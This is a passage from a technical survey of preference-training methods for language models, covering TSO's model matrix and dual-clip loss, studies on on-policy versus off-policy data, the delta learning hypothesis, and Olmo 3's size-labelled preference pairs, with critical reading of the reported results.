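The fresh answer may also matter less than it appears to. Without the complaint in the prompt, the chosen answers are ordinary samples from the current model, so at the start of a round their effect on the update averages to zero, as that of the rejected answers does in SPIN. The expected first step therefore only makes the disliked replies less probable. It does not control which answers become more probable instead, and Razin and colleagues' experiments showed that these can be bad ones. Later in the round, the loss favours the particular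 answers that the model happened to sample, including any mistakes in them.

This suggests that DRIFT should help less the more the model's replies surpass the old ones. Results for Gemma 3 12B fit this expectation. Its WildBench score rose from 60.77 to 61.73 in the first round, then fell to 60.88 in the second.

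## A grid of older, smaller and larger models: TSO

TSO (self-training with scaled preference optimisation) takes its rejected answers from a family of older and smaller models and adds some of the current model's own answers in every round, whereas DRIFT uses a fixed stock of disliked replies. Chen and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, published the method in September 2024 and tested it on a model with 66 billion parameters.

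### Three requirements for preference data

TSO's design follows from three properties that its developers think preference data should have.

- Diversity means that prompts cover many topics and tasks, and that answers, especially rejected ones, come from many different sources.
- Validity means that people or an AI have checked which answer is better.
- Adaptability means that new answers replace old ones as the model changes, so that it doesn't keep training on its predecessor's answers.

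Chen and colleagues credit ordinary DPO with diversity but neither of the other two. They credit self-rewarding with adaptability alone, because one model writes all the answers and no human feedback corrects its grading. They argue that raising the temperature adds only limited variety. The paper gives no measurements to support these judgements about how each method works.

### The model matrix

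A company that trains language models accumulates old versions and usually keeps several sizes. The "model matrix" arranges them in a grid, with versions along one side and sizes along the other. Kuaishou's grid had models with 13, 66 and 175 billion parameters. TSO assumes that newer and larger models write better answers, so it can label most answers as better or worse based on which model wrote them.

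| Source | Use |
|---|---|
| Human annotators | Chosen |
| Latest 175B model | Chosen |
| Earlier versions of the 66B model | Rejected |
| All versions of the 13B model | Rejected |
| Current 66B model | Either, depending on its score |

The formal definition is stricter. A model can supply rejected answers only if it is both older and smaller than the model being trained, which would exclude the earlier 66B versions. The experiments evidently used models that were older or smaller, not necessarily both.

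The 30,000 prompts came from a public set of conversations with an AI assistant, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, and Kuaishou's own collection. Annotators wrote an answer to each prompt.

### The evaluator and its threshold

When both answers come from the current model, their origin can't determine which one is labelled as preferred. Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tune a copy of the model to grade each answer for factuality, conciseness, logic and comprehension, using training examples scored by people and by AI. The example prompt in the appendix uses a scale from 2 to 10.

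The threshold is the average score of the current model's answers over all prompts. Answers that score above it go into the chosen pool, and the rest go into the rejected pool. The current model's answers may all clear the threshold on an easy prompt or all miss it on a hard one, but other models in the grid can then supply the missing side of the pair. If the model improves and the grading stays the same, the threshold rises, so an answer that would be chosen in the first round may be rejected in the third.

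The evidence that fine-tuning improved the evaluator consists of two examples. In one, a user asks the assistant which of the classic works it has taken part in impressed it most, and the assistant explains that an AI hasn't taken part in any. The original model gave this reply 2 points, and the fine-tuned evaluator gave it 8. But the evaluator's justification praises the reply for naming well-known films and books, which the reply doesn't do. In the other example, the score for a bare "2." in reply to a fill-in-the-blank question fell from 10 to 6 because the reply had no explanation. Chen and colleagues report no rate of agreement with human graders. Their printed scoring guide also barely separates 8 from 10, since both descriptions allow an answer that meets the main requirements and misses minor ones.

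### One prompt through a round

This invented example follows TSO's steps. One prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a long post about two flatmates who disagree over the heating.

1. The grid supplies a pair. A random draw picks the 175B model's summary over the annotator's as the chosen answer. Another draw picks a summary by an old 13B model, which confuses the two flatmates, as the rejected one.
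2. The current 66B model writes two new summaries, and the evaluator gives them 8.4 and 5.9. The average over all prompts is 7.1, so the first can serve as a chosen answer and the second as a rejected one.
3. The developers assemble 30,000 pairs, half from the grid and half from the current model's own answers, and split them into three parts.
4. The model trains on the first part, with a copy of itself as the reference model. The updated model then becomes the reference for the second part, and the same happens before the third.
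5. The updated model answers all the prompts again, and the next round begins.

The other models generated their answers once, before training began. A new draw may pick a different stored answer, but only the current model's half of the data reflects the training so far.

### Changing the reference within a round

Step 4, which the paper calls mini-batches iterative DPO, keeps the weight in the DPO gradient from shrinking away by copying the current model into the reference model, which resets the weight to one half. In an ordinary DPO run, Chen and colleagues saw the weight drop almost to zero within the first third of training, so the remaining data had little effect.

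Updating the reference also removes the penalty for the distance the model has already moved. TSO does this repeatedly, over three rounds of three parts each. As the arithmetic of updated references showed, repeated updates can concentrate probability on fewer answers, so they may reduce the variety TSO is designed to preserve.

Three DPO runs on 10,000 pairs each gave slightly higher scores than one run described as using all 30,000. AlignBench rose from 6.36 to 6.40, MT-Bench from 7.44 to 7.54, AlpacaEval 2 from 25.7% to 26.9% and Arena-Hard from 20.9% to 22.3%. The AlpacaEval 2 gain amounts to about nine of 805 questions, and the Arena-Hard gain to about seven of 500.

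### The dual-clip loss

During DPO training, Chen and colleagues also saw the implicit reward of the chosen answers fall, as happens in likelihood displacement. They attribute this to the way the loss ties the two answers together, and replace it with one that treats them separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dual-clip}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\gamma_w-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)+\max\big(0,\;\gamma_l+\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

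The first term raises the chosen answer's implicit reward until it reaches γ_w, which is set to 20. The second lowers the rejected answer's reward until it reaches −γ_l, with γ_l set to 10. Once an answer passes its limit, its term is zero and the answer no longer affects training.

Since β is 0.1, these limits correspond to a rise of 200 in the chosen answer's log-probability and a fall of 100 in the rejected one's. Many chosen answers can't reach the first limit. A 150-token answer with an average log-probability of −1 per token starts at −150 and can't rise above zero, so its implicit reward can't exceed 15. For such an answer, the first term is ordinary SFT at constant strength. A rejected answer's log-probability can fall without limit, so the second term can reach its cutoff. This fits the training curves, in which rejected answers began to drop out of the loss in the middle and later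 stages, and the chosen answers' rewards then rose.

In a test on 10,000 pairs, the new loss scored 28.9% against DPO's 25.7% on AlpacaEval 2, and 23.7% against 20.9% on Arena-Hard. Scores rose by only 0.03 on AlignBench and 0.11 on MT-Bench.

The DPO scores on all four benchmarks are identical in this test, where the run is labeled as using 10,000 pairs, and in the mini-batch test, where it is labeled as using 30,000. One of the labels is probably wrong. If the DPO run used 10,000 pairs, the mini-batch method narrowly beat it with three times as much data. If it used 30,000, the dual-clip loss beat it with a third of the data.

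The two changes also overlap. The dual-clip loss has no weight that fades as the answers separate, so it doesn't need a new reference to restore one. With this loss, changing the reference would let training push the rejected kind of answer down by up to another 100. The mini-batch test used the DPO loss, and the paper reports no run of the full method with either change removed, so how much each contributed to the main results is unknown.

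### Results over three rounds

| | AlignBench | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.08 | 6.99 | 17.5% | 15.4% |
| DPO | 6.40 | 7.49 | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| TSO, round 1 | 6.43 | 7.51 | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| TSO, round 2 | 6.74 | 7.49 | 26.4% | 26.9% |
| TSO, round 3 | 6.96 | 7.55 | 29.5% | 30.8% |

TSO doubled the starting model's Arena-Hard score and kept improving on three of the four benchmarks. The last round's gain was the smallest on all three, although Chen and colleagues see no sign of slowing. Nearly all the improvement on MT-Bench came in the first round.

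TSO's lead over DPO is large on AlignBench and Arena-Hard and small on the other two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO was ahead of TSO until the third round. Three other preference methods scored below DPO on every benchmark.

According to a footnote, the comparison methods trained on 30,000 pairs in which the human answer was chosen and the latest 175B model's answer was rejected. This makes the comparison much harder to interpret, because TSO takes chosen answers from that same model and assumes they are among the best available. The DPO run therefore learned to avoid the kind of answer that TSO learned to produce. Whenever the 175B model's answer was better than the annotator's, DPO trained on a wrong label.

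DPO still improved on all four benchmarks. Running it on TSO's pairs would have shown how much of TSO's lead came from the data and how much from the training procedure. Even if the lead came entirely from the data, that wouldn't show that variety caused it, because the two datasets also differ in which answers count as good.

### The self-rewarding variant that stalled

Chen and colleagues use a second comparison to test whether data from many models helps. They trained the same starting model for three rounds on the best and worst of its own answers. Its AlignBench score went from 6.08 to 6.22, then 6.12, then 6.21, while TSO reached 6.96. They conclude that answers from a single model carry that model's flaws into the next round.

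TSO calls the variant self-rewarding, but a separate model, Qwen2 72B, did the grading, so it is ordinary iterative DPO with an AI judge. The outcome is unusual for such a method. In the temporal self-rewarding experiments, a much smaller Llama model was still gaining on AlpacaEval 2 in its fourth round of grading itself.

The two runs differ in more than the number of models. TSO's chosen answers came partly from people and a 175B model, while the variant could learn only from the best of its own answers. Better chosen answers might explain the whole result. The judge and the loss also differed. To isolate the value of variety among the rejected answers, a developer would keep the chosen answers the same and compare rejected answers from one model with those from several.

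### Eight sources of rejected answers

Chen and colleagues compared eight models as sources of rejected answers. In each run, they kept human and 175B answers as the chosen ones, took all the rejected answers from one of the eight models, and trained for one round. They scored the results from 1 to 5 on an in-house test of 2,206 questions, on which the starting model scored 3.87.

| Source of rejected answers | Source's AlignBench score | Score after training |
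|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5.63 | 4.09 |
| Model 2 | 5.64 | 4.09 |
| Model 3 | 6.08 | 4.12 |
| Model 4 (the starting model) | 6.21 | 3.90 |
| Model 5 | 6.28 | 4.09 |
| Model 6 | 6.43 | 4.12 |
| Model 7 | 6.92 | 4.10 |
| Model 8 | 7.13 | 4.05 |

The text reports that rejecting the starting model's own answers caused "reverse alignment", a significant deterioration. The table shows a rise from 3.87 to 3.90, so the run did little good but no measurable harm. (The paper prints the gain as 0.3, ten times the actual difference.)

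TSO also recommends taking rejected answers from models slightly better or slightly worse than the one being trained, and states that much stronger or weaker models bring no improvement. But the seven other sources all brought clear improvements, with scores at most 0.07 apart. The weakest source did as well as Model 5, the closest in ability to the starting model.

It is also unclear which row belongs to the starting model. Its AlignBench score is 6.21 here but 6.08 everywhere else in the paper, and 6.08 is the score this table gives for Model 3. The difference may come from a separate grading run. But if the label is off by one row, rejecting the model's own answers gave one of the two best results.

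Chen and colleagues attribute the supposed harm to DPO making the model negate all its own answers. As with SPIN, though, the effect of rejecting a model's own samples averages to zero at the first step. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement directly by training an 8-billion-parameter model with a fixed set of good chosen answers and rejected answers taken from the current model throughout training. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the chosen answers alone.

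Rejecting a model's own answers therefore doesn't have to damage it. The results may differ from TSO's because Pan and colleagues kept sampling new rejected answers. In a single TSO round, the rejected answers stay the same while the model moves away from them, so their effects no longer cancel.

### Why the rejected source made so little difference

Pan and colleagues also found that the chosen answers matter more than the rejected ones. They sorted five answers to each prompt into quality levels with a reward model and trained on different pairs. With the best answer chosen, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5% whichever of the other four they rejected. With the worst answer rejected, it rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as they improved the chosen answer.

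Their formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss helps to explain this. Write π_w for the distribution of chosen answers and π_l for that of rejected answers, and assume that the two answers in a pair are independent draws. Then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The independence assumption suits labelling by origin, because the two answers come from separate sources. Training favours answers that the chosen source produces more often than the rejected source does. If two rejected sources differ mainly in bad answers that the chosen source hardly ever produces, the ratio of chosen to rejected frequency for those answers is small with either source, so the trained models are similar.

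The same formula gives a reason to take rejected answers from more than one model. Suppose one old model confuses names in 10% of its answers and invents figures in 1%, while another does the reverse. The chosen source makes each mistake 1% of the time. If only the first model supplies rejected answers, the ratio is 0.1 for confused names but 1 for invented figures, so training hardly discourages the second mistake. An equal mixture of the two models makes each mistake 5.5% of the time, so both ratios are 0.18. With β at 0.1, the exponent is 10, and both mistakes become very rare at the optimum.

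This is a plausible benefit of the model matrix, as long as the current model still makes both mistakes. But the eight-source experiment didn't test a mixture, so it can't show whether the benefit is real.

### Diversity without a measurement

TSO's central claim concerns the diversity of responses, but the paper never measures diversity of wording, meaning or approach. The closest it comes is an appendix on how scores vary. Chen and colleagues collected 64 answers to each question, scored them and calculated the shape of each distribution of scores. Most of the distributions were fairly flat, which they take to reflect "the overall diversity of the answers".

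Scores can't show how much answers differ, because two answers with nothing in common may get the same score, and an inconsistent grader may score near-identical answers differently. The appendix also doesn't compare one model's answers with those from the whole grid, or answers before training with answers after it.

One of TSO's findings weakens the case for using other models. For most questions, the scores were mainly high with a long tail of low ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the tail may contain very poor answers. The appendix doesn't make clear whether a single model wrote those 64 answers. If one did, drawing more samples from it would have been another way to find answers to use as rejected examples.

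### How far TSO trains itself

The paper describes TSO as self-training without an additional reward model. It reports that the chosen answer comes from a human in a quarter of the pairs, from the 175B model in another quarter, and from the model being trained in the remaining half. Much of the training is therefore imitation of people and of a larger model. After three rounds, the 66B model scored 6.96 on AlignBench, while the strongest model in the grid scored 7.13. The gains are compatible with a student model approaching its teacher's performance, but the paper doesn't include SFT on the chosen answers, which would have tested this explanation.

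The evaluator also does a reward model's job. It is a separate network, fine-tuned on data that includes human scores, and its grades decide which answers are chosen. Unlike the usual reward model, it writes a justification before the score and learns from scored examples instead of ranked pairs. TSO saves some labelling because its grid pairs need no scores, but it needs 30,000 written answers and a model more than twice the size of the one it trains.

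### Labelling by origin with other models

Later studies tested parts of TSO on smaller models, but none of the studies discussed here ran the full method. *DCRM* reports experiments that trained two Llama models on pairs of answers from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, a somewhat weaker model, with labels based only on which model wrote each answer. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

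| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| Gemma's answer always chosen | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Same pairs, labelled by a reward model | 20.0% | 14.1% |
| Model's own answers, labelled by a reward model | 22.8% | 22.4% |

The second and third rows use identical texts, so the difference in their results comes from the labels alone. The reward model preferred Mistral's answer in roughly 30% of pairs. On Arena-Hard, however, the smaller Llama did slightly better with the fixed labels than with the reward model's (14.9% against 13.6%), so the harm from fixed labels depends on the test. TSO probably had fewer wrong labels, since a 175B model should beat a 13B one more reliably than Gemma 2 beats Mistral.

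Another drawback of mixing models is that, as with SPIN, the model can learn superficial signs of who wrote an answer, such as the use of emojis. In the *DCRM* experiments, training worked better when the reward difference was large relative to the total difference between the texts. Variety within a pair can hide what made the chosen answer better, even though a varied dataset may help the model.

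The effect was stronger in training meant to make models refuse harmful requests. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models on several kinds of preference pairs and counted how often each model gave a fully harmful answer to 100 dangerous requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 64% when the chosen answers came from humans and the rejected ones from the model itself, and 56% when GPT-4o supplied the chosen answers. The rate was 30% when a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool of eleven models, and 16% when it picked both from the model's own answers. The same methods gave nearly equal results on general benchmarks.

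A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues suspect that, with DPO, the model learned the same superficial differences instead of learning to be safe. Equalising length, removing odd formatting and matching relevance all failed to fix the problem, so they couldn't identify those differences. The sources of the responses in TSO's grid pairs may be detectable in the same way. Safety is one of nine criteria in Kuaishou's in-house test, but the TSO paper reports only the overall average.

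### When other models' answers help

The starting model's ability affects which data work best. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained three models for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy and off-policy pairs. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback's mix of models. PairRM labelled both kinds of pairs, so the labelling didn't depend on where a pair came from. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

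| Data | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| One round, off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| One round, on-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

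Llama 3, already a finished chat model, always gained more from its own answers, while Phi-2 always gained more from other models' answers. Zephyr, which had gone through SFT but no preference training, needed other models' answers first and its own afterwards.

Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it first needs varied data that show what good answers look like. Once it writes good answers often enough, high-quality data help more, and its own samples can supply them. To find out which stage a model has reached, they take two of its answers and two off-policy answers to each prompt and use the preference model to compare the model's answers with the off-policy ones. If the model's own answers win more than half of the comparisons, they recommend on-policy data. The check used 2,000 prompts and about 3% of the resources needed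 for one pass of DPO training.

With two more models included, the check picked the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers. It won 58% of the comparisons but still gained more from off-policy data.

The evidence that variety matters in the first stage is weaker. Sun and colleagues define diversity as the difference between the log-probabilities of a pair's two answers, so two completely different answers can have zero diversity. Their main test gave Zephyr pairs written entirely by Llama 3, whose answers were better than UltraFeedback's but less diverse by this definition. In the first round, these pairs raised the win rate to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama 3 pairs raised it to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback.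 Answer quality alone therefore can't explain which data helped more. But two answers from one model probably differ less in quality than answers from two models, so a wider quality gap within pairs could explain UltraFeedback's first-round advantage just as well as variety could.

These results suggest that a model should depend less on other models' answers as it improves. TSO keeps the proportion of those answers at half in every round. The stage check would be hard to apply to TSO, because the grid contains answers both better and worse than the current model's. The model might lose most comparisons with the 175B model and win most with the 13B models, for an overall win rate near 50%.

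Pan and colleagues mixed the current model's answers into the rejected side of UltraFeedback pairs and varied their share. When the chosen answers were good, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share gave almost the same result. When the chosen answers were poor, either share raised the win rate by less than two points.

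## Model size as the label: delta learning and Olmo 3

TSO's model matrix ranks answers by the age and size of the model that wrote them, but people and a 175-billion-parameter model still write the good ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses neither. One small model writes every chosen answer, and a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one. Neither model needs to be better than the one being trained.

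### Learning from a difference

SFT on answers worse than a model's own tends to make the model worse. A preference pair also contains the difference between its two answers, which Geng and colleagues call the delta. Suppose one poor solution to a maths problem includes a single arithmetic check and another includes none. A model that already checks twice gains nothing by imitating either, but it may learn from the pair that more checking is better.

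The delta learning hypothesis holds that, for some natural preference pairs, preference training makes a model better than the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model can already write. SFT on the chosen answer would not help and could do harm. The hypothesis leaves open which pairs these are.

The idea was suggested by a pilot experiment in which Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models ranked near or above Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

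### Bold headings and a weaker sibling

Geng and colleagues next defined quality as the number of bold section headings in an answer, so that they could control it exactly. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings chosen over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings chosen over three | 1.1 |
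| DPO, three headings chosen over three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the three headings in its training responses, while DPO moved it far past three. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO. The 81.1 is also a warning that DPO can overshoot, since a pair indicates which direction to move the model but not how far. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading.

The second test used pairs that differed in general quality. Llama 3.1 8B and the smaller Llama 3.2 3B each answered 50,000 prompts, and DPO trained the larger model to prefer its own answers. Its average score across eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, and using SFT on the model's own answers instead lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the labels clearly mattered, though the gain of 0.4 points was small.

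### A 3B model over a 1.5B model

The full recipe starts from Tülu 3, a family of chat models with published training data. Its developers had used strong models, some with more than 70 billion parameters, to answer 271,000 prompts. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and the highest-scoring one for each prompt became the chosen answer.

Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter starting model but replaced the rest. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote all the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote all the rejected ones, and no judge compared them. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

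| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's data, labelled by GPT-4o | | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models therefore worked as well as data from far stronger ones. However, the averages don't show that Qwen 2.5 3B was much better at mathematics than the model it taught. It scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against the starting model's 31.2, so the trained model's rise to 42.6 could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The instruction-following test IFEval is clearer evidence for delta learning, because the trained model scored 78.6, higher than both the starting model (71.3) and its teacher (64.0).

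Model size also worked well as a substitute for a judge. When GPT-4o compared the answers in the best dataset, it agreed with the size labels on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same answers gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size labels alone. The recipe also worked on OLMo 2 7B, raising its average from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's own judge-labeled dataset gave 54.8.

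### How wide the gap has to be

The Qwen 2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pairing and trained the same starting model separately on each dataset. GPT-4o rated 10,000 answers from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and they measured the quality gap between two models as the difference in their average ratings.

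Benchmark scores rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Tülu 3's data followed the same trend. Its chosen answers had a higher average rating than Qwen 2.5 3B's (4.44 against 3.98), but both datasets had gaps beyond the point where scores stop rising.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly when it was low. When they came from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which scored 11.4 points below the starting model, the gain was smaller than the gap between the chosen and rejected models predicted. Once the model writing the chosen answers was about as good as the starting model, using a stronger one added little. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that better chosen answers matter more than worse rejected ones. But in their runs with a fixed rejected answer, improving the chosen answer also widened the gap between the two.

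Training the model to prefer 72B answers over 32B or 14B answers harmed it. The probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell during training, as in likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall hurts most when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. Size labels are probably also less reliable when two models are nearly equal. Neither explanation accounts for why training on 32B over 14B answers did not push the model below its starting score.

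On reasoning tasks, the benefit of a wider gap between the models that write the chosen and rejected answers depends on the test. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems, always using a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones. Taking the chosen answers from stronger models hardly changed the trained model's maths scores but steadily improved its results in science and code.

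Lee and colleagues also investigated what the useful difference between chosen and rejected solutions consists of. Using pairs from a single 4-billion-parameter model, they varied whether each solution reached the right answer. All four combinations, including wrong solutions chosen over correct ones, raised maths accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. The result fits equally well with a gain that doesn't depend on the labels at all, which a run with random labels could have tested.

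### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts points into two classes. Each point is a vector x of d independent normal random numbers, and its true class depends on which side of a plane it lies. The direction θ\* perpendicular to that plane describes the correct rule. Every other model is a direction too, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ\*. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, and 90° gives 50%, the same as guessing.

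The student has direction θ₀ and the two teachers have θ_c and θ_r, all scaled here to length one. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of their angles to θ\*, and assume that α_c is larger than α_r, so the first teacher is more accurate. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Both teachers label each point. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's.
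2. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Only their disagreements move the student.
3. Averaged over all points, each step moves the student in the direction v = θ_c − θ_r.
4. The part of v that points along θ\* has length α_c − α_r. This is positive however poor the teachers are.
5. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors, and it can outweigh the useful part if it resembles the student's own errors.

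The student is sure to improve at first if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,e_v\rangle>0$$

Here e₀ and e_v are the components of θ₀ and v perpendicular to θ\*. The first term is the gap between the teachers multiplied by the student's room for improvement. The second measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is usually small for randomly drawn teachers. With a student at 80% accuracy and teachers at 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs meet the condition once d exceeds 2,000.

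The theorem also requires batches that grow with d, a small learning rate and a limited number of steps. It then guarantees an improvement of order κ² with high probability.

That improvement can be tiny. Suppose the errors of all three models in the same example are at right angles to one another. The student's accuracy then peaks at only 80.2%, and endless training would lower it to 57%, below the worse teacher's. If the two teachers' errors instead point in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the student can reach 87%. This may be a reason to take both teachers from one family, as Geng and colleagues always did.

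It is unclear how far the theorem applies to language models. Different models train on overlapping text, so a teacher's errors may resemble the student's more than random errors would. DPO also gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one, whereas the loss in the theorem keeps the weight constant.

### The preference data for Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers used the method on a larger scale. Their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes one preference dataset for the Think models and another for the Instruct models.

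For Olmo 3 Think, Qwen3 32B generated the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with written reasoning. The developers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 150,000 of the dataset's 200,000 pairs. They used model size as the label partly because judging works best with answers from many models, and few open models showed their reasoning. They filtered the chosen answers but not the rejected ones, because they thought a faulty rejected answer might provide a useful contrast.

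| Model | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B after SFT (development version) | 70.3 |
| The same, after more SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| The same, after DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

The pairs helped where imitation did harm, as the hypothesis predicts. But Qwen3 32B scored almost 13 points higher than the model being trained, so this result doesn't test learning from two weak models. The developers conjecture that SFT failed because Olmo 3 had already been trained to imitate better reasoning than Qwen's. DPO also provided a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After 1,000 further steps of reinforcement learning, the model averaged 74.1 with the DPO stage and 71.9 without it.

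The Instruct dataset has about 260,000 pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that 125,000 were labelled by model size, 125,000 were judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 came from multi-turn conversations. The size-labelled pairs came from the same two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off.

When the developers replaced the older judge and answering models with better ones, the judged pairs at first did no better than the data for OLMo 2. They suspected that nearly every answer was now good, which left little contrast within a pair. They then deliberately lowered the quality of the rejected answers by always including answers from weak models in the pool and always using the worst answer as the rejected one.

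| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (development version after SFT) | 51.9 |
| Older data from OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New judge and new models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size labels only | 57.6 |
| Size labels and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The quality gap can therefore close without any self-training, because the available models have all become good. *Olmo 3* presents the last row as evidence that the two kinds of pairs complement each other. About two-thirds of that row's advantage over size labels alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. Without that benchmark, the advantage is one point.

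The best number of pairs depended on the benchmark. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at 75,000 to 100,000 size-labelled pairs and then began to drop, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. The developers therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. They also limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, because Qwen3 32B's answers tended to be much longer than the smaller model's.

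### Whether borrowed pairs count as self-training

In the test with Llama 3.1 8B, the model wrote its own chosen answers, so that run was self-training, with each answer labeled by which model wrote it. SPIN does the opposite and always rejects the model's own answer. The full recipe and Olmo 3's data are further from self-training, because other models write both answers and there is only one round. They are included here because they also choose a winner without a reward model.

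Labelling by model size still involves a judgement of quality. Both Qwen models had already been post-trained, and the size rule depends on the larger one having come out better. The rule can fail when the models come from different families. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that Gemma 2 2B outperforms Qwen1.5 4B with half as many parameters.

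One advantage over self-training is that when other models write both answers in a pair, the gap between them doesn't shrink as the trained model's own answers become more uniform. But the chosen answers also don't improve as the model does. After one round, Geng and colleagues' best model scored 5.9 points higher than the model that wrote its chosen answers. A second round on the same pairs would probably add less, because the chosen answers would now be clearly weaker than the trained model's own, but they did not report a second round.

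A developer could instead run repeated rounds in which the current model writes the chosen answers and a smaller sibling writes the rejected ones. The Llama test is in effect the first round of such a scheme. Its chosen answers were generated greedily, with the model taking the most probable token at every step, so raising their probability makes the model even more likely to write what it would have written anyway. That may reduce variety from one round to the next, though none of these studies measured this.

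### Everything else that differs between two models

A dataset of responses from two models contains less variety than one with responses from many. Geng and colleagues counted 11.0 million distinct two-token sequences in the chosen answers in Tülu 3's data and 6.6 million in those from Qwen 2.5 3B, although the Qwen answers were 60% longer on average. The model trained on the less varied data did just as well on the benchmarks.

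A more serious problem is that, as with SPIN and TSO, the model can learn signs of who wrote an answer. Curci and colleagues put a number on this. Suppose the chosen model shows some habit, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its answers, and the rejected model in a smaller share p_r. Someone who sees only the bullet points guesses the label correctly when the chosen answer alone has them, guesses wrongly when the rejected answer alone has them, and tosses a coin otherwise. If the two models write independently, the chance of a correct guess is

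$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_c-p_r)$$

With shares of 80% and 30%, that is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same models doesn't lower it. In a pool of many models, a model that often uses bullet points is preferred in some pairs and rejected in others, so bullet points predict the label less well, unless better models use more of them.

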